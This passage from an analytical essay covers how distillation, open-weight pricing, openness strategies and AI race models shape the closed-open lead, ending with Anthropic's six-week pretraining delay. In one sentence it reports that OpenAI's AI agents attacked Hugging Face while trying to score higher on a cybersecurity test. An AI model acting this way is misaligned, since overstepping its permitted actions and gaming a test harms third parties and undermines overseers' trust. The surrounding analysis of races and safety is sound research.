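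They may not have to build all the practice tasks themselves, though. Reinforcement learning for agents takes place in environments, such as a simulated computer with a coding task and an automatic check of the result. Lambert (2026) says in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and that their followers, often Chinese, later buy them at a steep discount. He thinks people who credit distillation for China's progress are overlooking this. If he is right, some of the closed labs' investment reaches open developers through ordinary suppliers, without a leak or a broken contract.

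Distilled models may also be good at a narrow set of tasks and disappointing elsewhere, as Epoch suspects. Anthropic partly disagrees, saying that in its own research a student model gained general reasoning ability, which could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the teacher's answers contained little about either. It also says it found large gains from fewer exchanges than the accused labs had collected. Anthropic is well placed to run such experiments, but its report gives no scores, and the company has an interest in making distillation sound powerful. Both views may be partly right, because a student can improve at many things and still improve most at whatever its developer chose to copy.

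Closed labs can also refuse to sell access to their strongest models. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. But withholding a model costs the lab sales, so this works best for models the lab had other reasons to restrict.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured it. Anthropic wrote in February that the accused labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but a count of exchanges shows only how much data a company collected, and perhaps how much the company valued it. MiniMax, for example, allegedly redirected nearly half of its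 traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

Epoch's guess can be roughly converted into months of progress. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a threefold saving is worth about three and a half months and a fivefold saving about five. Without distillation, an open developer that now trails by six months might trail by ten or eleven. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the saving applies to the whole model and that the developer would have nothing to use instead. A developer that lost access to Claude could still distil Kimi or DeepSeek, whose weights are free.

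Analysing the models' writing doesn't settle the question either. Some researchers compare which words and phrases different models overuse, and build a family tree from the similarities. One reading of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. But Epoch isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's. Models can also sound alike because they trained on the same web pages, many of which now contain text from chatbots.

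A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one on a closed model's answers and one on the best freely available substitute, and compare them on private benchmarks. Anthropic seems to have done something close to the first half of this experiment. Outsiders would learn far more from the scores, the trained model's size and the number of exchanges than from another count of suspicious requests.

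Hacking provides an imperfect test in the meantime, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from its launch in April 2026. Ruberry reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. If Anthropic is right that nobody tried to distil the Mythos models, Z.ai reached that level in under six months without training on their answers. Weaker Claude models may still have helped, since Anthropic's September report also accuses Z.ai of distilling Claude Opus 4.8.

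## Prices, investment and the decision to release weights

A closed lab that introduces a new ability can charge a lot for it until somebody offers about the same thing for less. An open-weight model that matches the lab's model usually brings the price down, because any company with enough chips can then sell access to the open model for little more than it costs to run. The lag between closed and open models therefore limits how long a lab has to earn back what it spent on research.

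### What four extra months are worth

Suppose that a lab spends $500 million on developing a model. It sells 10 trillion tokens a month at $10 per million tokens, and running the model costs $2 per million. As soon as an open-weight model matches it, the lab has to cut its price to $3 to keep its customers. With these invented numbers, the first year looks like this:

| | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead |
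|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the high price | $400 million | $800 million |
| Revenue at the low price | $240 million | $120 million |
| Cost of running the model | $240 million | $240 million |
| Left to pay for development | $400 million | $680 million |
| Profit after development | −$100 million | $180 million |

Doubling the lead raises revenue by only 44%, but it turns a loss into a profit. Customers also take time to adopt a new model, so the later months of a lead can be worth far more than the early ones. If sales start at 2 trillion tokens in the first month and grow by 2 trillion every month, the lab sells 20 trillion tokens at the high price during a four-month lead and 72 trillion during an eight-month one.

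The example leaves out two things that help the lab. The leading labs have been releasing models about every seven weeks, so they usually have a newer model to sell at the high price when an open model catches up with the old one. Customers may also keep paying the old price after a cheaper model of similar quality appears, as most did in 2025.

### Who uses open models, and at what price

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied this with data from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. They combined its price and usage data with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis and ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

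Open models cost 84% less than closed ones, weighted by use. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that open models had about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and usually caught up within 13 weeks. Closed models still accounted for about 80% of tokens and more than 95% of revenue.

Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers picked a closed model even though an open one scored higher and cost less. Moving all this use to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. On OpenRouter alone, customers would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025. Nagle and Yue scaled this up using three estimates of the whole market's size, ranging from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion, and got savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Their preferred figure is $24.8 billion a year.

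That number is based on the assumption that the rest of the market makes the same choices as OpenRouter's customers, who have picked a service designed for switching between models. It also leaves out the cost of switching and anything else buyers care about besides price and test scores. Most of the money wouldn't be a gain to society as a whole, because closed labs would lose what customers saved.

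*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, December 2025) is a larger study of the same platform by a team from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It covers records of more than 100 trillion tokens, which include the time, model, length and price of each request, but not the text. Between November 2024 and November 2025, open-weight models from China averaged 13% of weekly tokens and those from elsewhere 13.7%. By the end of the period, open-weight models together had about a third of tokens. Their use jumped when strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 came out and stayed up afterwards, which suggests that people were doing more than trying them out.

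Aubakirova and colleagues described an open-weight share of roughly 30% of tokens as the current equilibrium. But OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, shows that share rising from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, which implies that customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for them.

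Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar service and saw a similar change. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* puts the share at 36% in July, and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) puts it at 56% in August.

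| Period | Platform | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | about 20% | under 5% | Nagle and Yue |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | nearly 9% | Vercel |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | not given | Kitson |
| November 2026 | OpenRouter | 73–78% | just over 25% | OpenRouter |

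The spending column is a better measure of what buyers value, because a token is a poor unit of work. By November 2026, software agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens. An agent sends its earlier instructions and files back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, while the average request from a person contained about 3,500. Much of the agent's input is repeated text that the provider has stored, and new input costs nearly eight times as much per token as stored input. If people run long, repetitive jobs on cheap open-weight models and send the difficult ones to Claude, the open-weight models' share of tokens will overstate their share of useful work.

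Repetition also explains part of the fall in prices. The average price on OpenRouter dropped from $0.88 per million paid tokens in early January to $0.14 in late November. OpenRouter attributes 33% of the drop to reuse of stored input and 28% to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. So competition from open models mattered, but most of the fall had other causes. An average like this can also fall without any company changing its list price.

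All these platforms are also a small and unusual part of the market. In late 2025, a16z's *State of AI* put OpenRouter at just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own API had averaged 8.6 trillion in October. The platforms' data also leaves out chatbot subscriptions. It misses some open-model use too, by companies that run the models on their own chips or buy directly from a specialist host. One such host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Lambert, who runs a public dashboard that collects measures of open-model adoption, calls every existing one "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

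Use of open-weight models grew a great deal in 2026, and their share of spending on OpenRouter rose about fivefold from a very low level.

### Why buyers pay more for closed models

The eightfold or tenfold difference in price is partly due to the mix of models, since much of the open-weight traffic goes to small, cheap ones such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which handled nearly a fifth of Vercel's tokens in July. The difference is smaller among the most capable models. Using list prices from August 2026, Mozilla finds that an open model scoring two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index costs 30% as much.

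Buyers of Fable still pay more than three times as much for two points. The higher price can be worth paying when mistakes are expensive. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The closed model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while the open one costs 50 cents and succeeds 70% of the time. If each failure takes up $60 of an engineer's time, the expected cost is $17 with the closed model (5 + 0.2 × 60) and $18.50 with the open one (0.5 + 0.3 × 60), so the closed model is cheaper overall despite costing ten times as much per attempt. If a failure costs only $20, the open model is cheaper, at $6.50 against $9. The expected costs are equal when a failure costs $45.

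A benchmark average may also hide differences that matter to a particular buyer. Mozilla finds the largest gap in professional knowledge work, where experts compare models' answers. Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 there by 92 Elo points, which means it wins about 63% of comparisons. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. A law firm with very long documents would care much more about that result than about an overall index.

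Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the most impressive improvements in closed models don't show up on public benchmarks. This would explain why people keep buying models that look like bad value in Nagle and Yue's data. The claim is hard to check because nobody has measured this advantage, and habit or good marketing could explain the purchases just as well.

Some of the reasons have nothing to do with the model. Mozilla surveyed developers in 2026 and found that more of them used open models than closed ones, 79% against 71%, but that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Asked about the challenges of open models, 27% named the cost of infrastructure and computing, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Closed labs sell a finished service with security certifications included.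 A company that runs an open model itself has to provide all this, and the price per token doesn't include the staff who do it. (Mozilla campaigns for open software, but this finding is hardly flattering to it.)

Nagle told Eastwood that switching to an open model may also be expensive at first, even if it pays off in the long run, because companies build and refine a whole set of tools around one closed model. He considers other worries mistaken, especially the fear that using an open model makes private data public. A company can run the model on its own servers without sending its data elsewhere.

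Buyers who stay with closed models because of habit or switching costs should gradually leave once a comparable open model has been available for a while, whereas buyers who need the extra quality will stay until open models have it too. The rise in open-weight spending during 2026 fits both explanations, since open models improved over the same months.

### What spillovers do to investment

When an open developer matches a closed lab's model, customers pay less for the same capability, and people who could never have afforded it can use it. The closed lab loses revenue, a loss it would have expected when it decided how much to spend. In the example at the start, a lab that expects a four-month lead won't develop a model that costs more than $400 million. With an eight-month lead, it could spend up to $680 million. If copying is quick, models that cost between those amounts don't get built,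 even when customers would have paid for them.

Jamison and Yu (discussed later in this section) call this a classic tension between a firm's need to profit from its inventions and the benefits of spreading them. AI companies already face it in practice, since Epoch AI identifies research costs as the main reason they aren't yet profitable. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi also raises the issue of fairness, arguing that if the claims about distillation are right, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Open developers would then also have a stake in the labs' profits, because they would have less to copy if the labs cut their research.

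However, a short lead can also make a lab invest more. A lab whose best model will lose its premium in four months has to have the next one ready by then, while a lab with a two-year lead could take longer. The public data don't separate these two effects. In April 2026, Epoch compared the American data-centre boom favourably in scale with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks, so the fear of cheap copies has not stopped investment. No one knows whether labs would have spent even more with longer leads.

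Financial markets offer a more unusual kind of evidence. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) tracked yields on long-term US government bonds from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 47 model releases (23 open and 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025. Because these periods often overlapped, he also estimated the effects with a regression that lets one day count toward several releases and subtracts the general trend.

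Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. When Björkegren pooled both kinds of release, the effect was roughly zero. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, whose sample was mostly closed models, found only a fall.

Björkegren's data can't distinguish between possible explanations for this pattern. One is that it reflects investors' views on who will profit from AI. Open models might, for instance, lead many ordinary companies to borrow for their own computers, which would push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi's approach suggests instead that closed releases lower expectations of economic growth or make both extreme abundance and human extinction seem less likely. Björkegren did not find that a model's quality, its distance from the frontier or its Chinese origin made a meaningful difference,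 which makes openness a more plausible cause. But 47 releases is a small sample, the rise around open releases is statistically weaker than the fall around closed ones, and the method assumes that labs don't time their releases in a way that tracks the bond market. The study doesn't show that open models reduce investment, but the pattern is odd enough to deserve another look in a few years.

### A model of when openness pays

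*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) examines when a company should open its model, considering three companies over two periods. An incumbent sells access to a model. A deployer, such as a maker of coding tools, adapts the model into an application. In the second period an entrant offers a rival model at a low fee.

The incumbent first chooses a fee *w*, which can be high or low, and a level of openness *η*. Openness here includes documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. The deployer earns *θ* for every unit of use and pays the incumbent *w* of it. Making an application of quality *Q* costs the deployer

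cQ² / (1 + η)

so openness makes adaptation cheaper. In the model, use equals quality, and the deployer's best choice is Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c. A lower fee or a more open model leads to a better application.

In the second period, openness comes back to hurt the incumbent. Whatever it published also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model, and divides the cost of doing so by 1 + η. On the other side, the deployer has learned how to work with the incumbent's model, which divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where *k* is the strength of this learning. With everything else equal, the deployer stays if

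kQ ≥ η

The incumbent then has three sensible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In Harvest, it opens its model completely, charges the high fee while it can and lets the deployer leave. In Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to make the deployer stay. In Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a lot, and the incumbent can then be fairly open without losing the deployer.

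Putting the values from one of the paper's illustrations into its formulas (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5) gives these results:

| Strength of learning, k | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | Deployer's later choice | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Leaves | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays | 9.0 |

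Openness falls sharply and then rises again as learning gets stronger. A company may therefore be open either because it has given up on keeping its customers or because it is confident they'll stay.

The model also suggests that forcing companies to be open can backfire. If a law required openness of 1.5 in the last row's case, the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer even at the low fee, since kQ would be 1.41. It would go back to Harvest and raise the fee, making the first application 39% worse than it would have been. The second would be 9% better, because the entrant's model would be easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call it an openness trap when the early loss outweighs the later gain. With these numbers it doesn't, because the second application is much more valuable to users than the first. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models.

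Subsidies can go wrong in a similar way. If the government pays part of the deployer's fee, an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate may switch to Defend and raise its fee by more than the subsidy. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* examines how a regulator should define "open source" when developers get legal exemptions for meeting the definition, as they do under the EU's AI Act.

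The biggest limitation is that Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying AI models fixed. No one in their economic model decides how much to spend on research, so we can't use it to learn whether openness weakens the incentive to develop better AI models. It covers only how companies keep customers when two AI models are roughly equally good. That is a fair description of how an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier competes with other open models, but less so of how it competes with Claude Fable 5.2.

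### Estimates from real releases

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to count how many developers built on each of 95 models every month between July 2023 and October 2025. The models came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six items, including the licence, disclosure of data and ease of fine-tuning.

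More openness attracted more developers to weak models but fewer to strong ones. If *q* is a model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, Jamison and Yu estimate the effect of openness on the log-odds of adoption as

6.453 − 14.923q

Raising openness by 0.1 increases the odds of adoption by about 48% for a model of median quality (0.169), but reduces them by about 19% for the best model in the data (0.575). The effect changes sign at a quality of 0.43. Jamison and Yu suspect that strong models are too large for most people to run, which makes the freedom to modify them less useful.

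The study also found that models with more outside developers tended to have better successors. A hundred extra developers corresponded to a gain of about 0.05, which is large on this scale. Outsiders publish data, fine-tuning recipes and bug reports that the original developer can use. But the estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant. Developers of popular models may also simply have more money to spend on the next one.

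Finally, they estimated that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and concluded that firms open their models mainly for long-term gains. Only Qwen had a short-term benefit that was clearly above zero. I would put less weight on this conclusion than on the adoption figures, 

because the method assumes that every firm chose its openness to maximise its profit. Whenever the short-term benefits fall short of the costs, the method has to attribute the rest to the future. Every model in the data also has open weights, so the study compares more and less generous releases and can't show what a firm gains by releasing weights at all.

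### Who opens and who closes

Both papers fit a simple account in which firms open their models when they are behind and close them as they catch up. A trailing firm has little price premium to lose, since customers can already get something better elsewhere, and releasing weights brings it users, attention and other people's improvements. A leading firm that released its weights would be giving away what its customers pay for.

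OpenAI behaves as this account predicts. It keeps its flagship closed, and the gpt-oss models it released were well below its best. It gave up little revenue and gained a place among the open models that developers build on. By November 2025, about four months after the release, OpenRouter's customers had sent 1.65 trillion tokens through OpenAI's open models, according to Aubakirova and colleagues.

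Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek released R1, and Epoch reports that Baidu cited DeepSeek as a motive. Once customers could download a strong Chinese model for free, Baidu could no longer expect to charge much for a comparable one.

Alibaba has more to gain from openness than most developers because it also sells cloud computing. People can download Qwen for free, but many pay Alibaba to run it for them. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen. This may be why Qwen was the only developer with a clear short-term benefit in Jamison and Yu's estimates. Epoch nevertheless saw signs in early 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, as we'd expect if its best models had become good enough to sell.

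Both motives fit Amazon's release of Ergo. The model was about six months behind the closed frontier, so Amazon had no frontier price premium to lose. Most users will also have to rent chips to run it, and Amazon rents out chips. The licence protects that business by requiring larger hosting companies to sign a separate contract. Amazon hasn't said that this is the reason for the licence terms, but they would make little sense if it only wanted as many people as possible to use the model.

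Meta released Llama's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked them within about a week. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, then released Llama 2 openly that July. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay that open models were the way forward, partly because outsiders would help improve them. Meta also said that selling access to models wasn't its business model.

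In April 2026, however, Meta introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights. Meta was not in the lead at the time. Its previous open model, Llama 4 Maverick, had disappointed, and Cloutier and colleagues say it ended the excitement R1 had created about open models. A firm that closes its model while behind doesn't fit the simple account, unless it expects to lead soon or has found a new way to make money from access. Meta also said it would "eventually" offer open versions, so it may only have wanted to delay them.

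Open developers also want revenue. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Mozilla calls this the first rise in list prices by an open developer. DeepSeek can raise prices only so far, because its weights remain free and other hosts can undercut it.

Governments may soon make part of this decision for companies. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

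If the draft rules take effect in this form, a Chinese developer with a restricted model could sell access to foreigners more easily than it could give them the weights. That would add to the commercial reason firms near the frontier already have to close their strongest models. The effect could still be small, because the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Much depends on which models are on the final list. The rules would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

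### Cheap models or a lasting premium

AI models may be becoming a commodity, like electricity or steel, which buyers choose mainly by price. Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model with roughly GPT-4's ability fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold every year. On OpenRouter, closed models' share of spending fell from over 95% to about 75% in little more than a year. Cloutier and colleagues write that a commodity market would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins, although they are less pessimistic about the labs themselves.

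The other reading is that old abilities become cheap while new ones stay expensive. OpenRouter's customers spent 8.4 times as much in late November as in early January. Closed models lost share over that period, but even if they had taken every dollar in January, spending on them must have grown about sixfold. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* found the same split at Vercel in June, when Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending. It suggested that open models may win a lot of volume well before they win much revenue.

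Interconnects gives two reasons to expect the premium to last. Closed labs increasingly train their agents in complex practice environments, which are easier to hide than a model's answers. Their models are also moving into specialised work such as law and health care, where buyers are harder to persuade and a high benchmark score may not be enough.

Both readings can be right about different parts of the market. For translation and simple summaries, most customers probably won't pay for quality above a certain level, and open models have reached that level or soon will. No such limit is in sight for programming and scientific research, so a lab that stays four months ahead can keep charging for that lead. Its income then depends on how much of its customers' work still needs the newest model.

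So far that has been enough to support a very large business, but since early October 2026, weekly spending on OpenRouter has not kept up with token growth. OpenRouter thinks customers may have started to manage their AI costs more carefully. Those who do will probably begin with the jobs that an open model can already do.

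## The lead, racing and time for safety work

A lab that is ahead can use part of its lead to test a finished model for longer, improve the security around its weights or postpone training the next model, and still come first. If its closest rival is only a week behind, it would lose first place by delaying two weeks. People who worry about advanced AI therefore care about leads for reasons other than revenue.

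### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

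Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where *e* is their enmity towards the winner. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to cut corners unless the first amount is larger, so the leader can afford

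s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead reduces that to 40%, and so does halving the enmity.

The paper's formulas also give the chance of disaster before anyone knows who will lead. With μ = 2, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
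|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more information both make the race more dangerous here. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities too, even a very strong leader takes risks if the second team is close. The order of the last two columns reverses when both enmity and μ are low. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing, because nobody could tell how hard AI would be. Developers in 2026 can read each other's benchmark scores on the day of a release.

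The formula uses the leading team's lead over the second team, whoever that is. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave both companies a model score of 174 in late November 2026, so the closed labs' lead over Moonshot barely affects this calculation. Open research can still affect it by helping one closed lab catch up with another, as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm reportedly did for some of OpenAI's American competitors.

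### What openness does to the race

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers a leading developer and a pool of competitors with nearly the same technology. If they all have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more competitors end up close to the leader.

Bostrom then supposes that a way of controlling an advanced AI takes six more months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. In a close race, a developer that stops to do this may lose the lead to one that doesn't. If enough teams are competing, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system perform worse. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead.

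He considered losing this option to pause more important than any general speed-up from openness, which he expected to be modest. But his view of openness depended on what developers shared. He thought sharing safety methods was unambiguously good as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about a project's goals, because rivals who expect to benefit from someone else's success have less reason to hurry, which would mean lower enmity in the 2013 model.

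Openness about science and source code is harder to judge. If advanced AI is still far off, whatever developers publish now will have spread anyway by the time it matters, so early openness does little harm. Shortly before advanced AI arrives, openness could remove the leader's chance to slow down. Bostrom suggested that a project might start open and close later, which is roughly what the biggest labs have done since. But he noted that a developer that can close whenever it likes hasn't really committed to sharing the benefits.

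### When a small lead decides the race

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage can be worth a large risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. As before, each chooses a level of safety and loses the same amount of performance, so its performance is k = x − s, where *x* is its capability. State 1 then wins with probability

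P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

*e* is the usual mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, the winner is random, whatever the states do. As *m* grows, the better performer wins more reliably, until the race works as it did in the 2013 model.

For example, a race between two teams looking for a new drug by trial and error is indecisive, because the weaker team may get lucky and test the right molecule first. A race between two companies building a larger version of an engine they both understand is more decisive, because the company that is ahead halfway through will probably finish first.

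The next table shows how much this matters. The last column follows from the paper's formulas for two states that have an enmity of 0.9 and know they are equally capable. Each state chooses a safety level of 2 / (0.9m) or 1, whichever is lower.

| Decisiveness, m | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.3 | Safety that two equal states choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 1 |
| 2 | 65% | 1 |
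| 6 | 86% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.11 |

When *m* is 1, a state that gives up a tenth of its safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 52.5%, which isn't worth the extra danger. When *m* is 20, the same sacrifice raises the chance of winning to 88%.

Revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners if they discover they are close. In an indecisive race, even close rivals have little reason to cut corners, so the reduction in competition matters more and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy. Revealing capabilities raises the risk only when the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main illustration, this switch happens when decisiveness, m, is 6.

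The American missile programme shows how secrecy can speed up a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check, believed it was behind, and built up its own arsenal quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, a public demonstration by a close rival had this effect. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

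Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and when competitors expect fast progress. Both conditions fit the big labs in 2026. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held first place within about a year, and those that lost it stayed in business, so being first with a single model has not decided much. The race would become far more decisive if AI research assistants let a lab turn a small lead into a large one. Outsiders would then most want to know how close the labs were, but publishing that information would also be most dangerous.

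The paper also considers a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then suffers less of the harm from its own carelessness and takes fewer precautions, which raises the overall risk of disaster. This version is closer to AI development, where several labs run powerful models at the same time. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution readers against relying too much on any one theoretical model, including theirs.

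A lead can also make the follower more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If publication helps it catch up, it may start taking risks it would otherwise have avoided.

### When sharing changes who wins

All these models take the developers' capabilities as given. In another model, meant to explain why academic scientists share so much, research groups race to make a series of discoveries, and the first to make each one gets all the credit. In several versions, sharing information lets every group make discoveries sooner without changing its chance of being first, so groups do better by sharing everything than by sharing nothing.

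That result fails if sharing speeds up some groups more than others. Suppose that discoveries come at random, and that a closed lab and an open developer make them at the following invented rates:

| | Lab's discoveries per year | Open developer's discoveries per year | Average wait for the next one | Chance that the lab is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 3 | 1 | 3 months | 75% |
| Sharing doubles both rates | 6 | 2 | 1.5 months | 75% |
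| Sharing helps the open developer more | 3.6 | 3 | 1.8 months | 55% |

In the last case the lab has a reason to keep its work secret, and the open developer may then stop sharing too.

A common argument for publishing training methods is that closed labs gain less from them than open developers do. If that is true, publication hardly brings forward the date on which a lab builds something dangerous, but it narrows the lab's lead over open developers. If the labs gain in the same proportion, they keep their lead, but everyone reaches dangerous systems sooner. The argument is therefore a reason to worry less about dangerous systems arriving sooner and more about the labs' lead shrinking.

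Safety research probably doesn't change who wins, so labs have a reason to share it while keeping their training methods private. OpenAI and Anthropic largely do this when they publish interpretability work. The incentives in academic science also don't carry over well to companies. In another model, scientists get credit for each stage of a project that they are first to publish. The early stages bring the most credit relative to the effort, so scientists publish as soon as they can. AI companies, however, make most of their money at the end, when they have a model to sell.

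### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model provides a partial test. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had pushed back pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment.

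In the 2013 model, two rivals who know they are evenly matched take no precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI were about even, yet Anthropic waited. This is some evidence that the race is less decisive, or the companies less hostile, than the bleakest version of the model assumes. OpenAI had also paused earlier in the year. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it stopped training after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

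But the delay may have slowed Anthropic very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the median result, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic is delaying one training run, but its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

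If Anthropic gets six weeks to improve security and loses only a few days' progress, the pause is worthwhile, at least for reducing risks from the new model itself. It does little about risks from the research that continues in the meantime. Such a small loss also tells us little about whether a lab would give up a large part of its lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one batch of models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway, which outsiders can't currently rule out.

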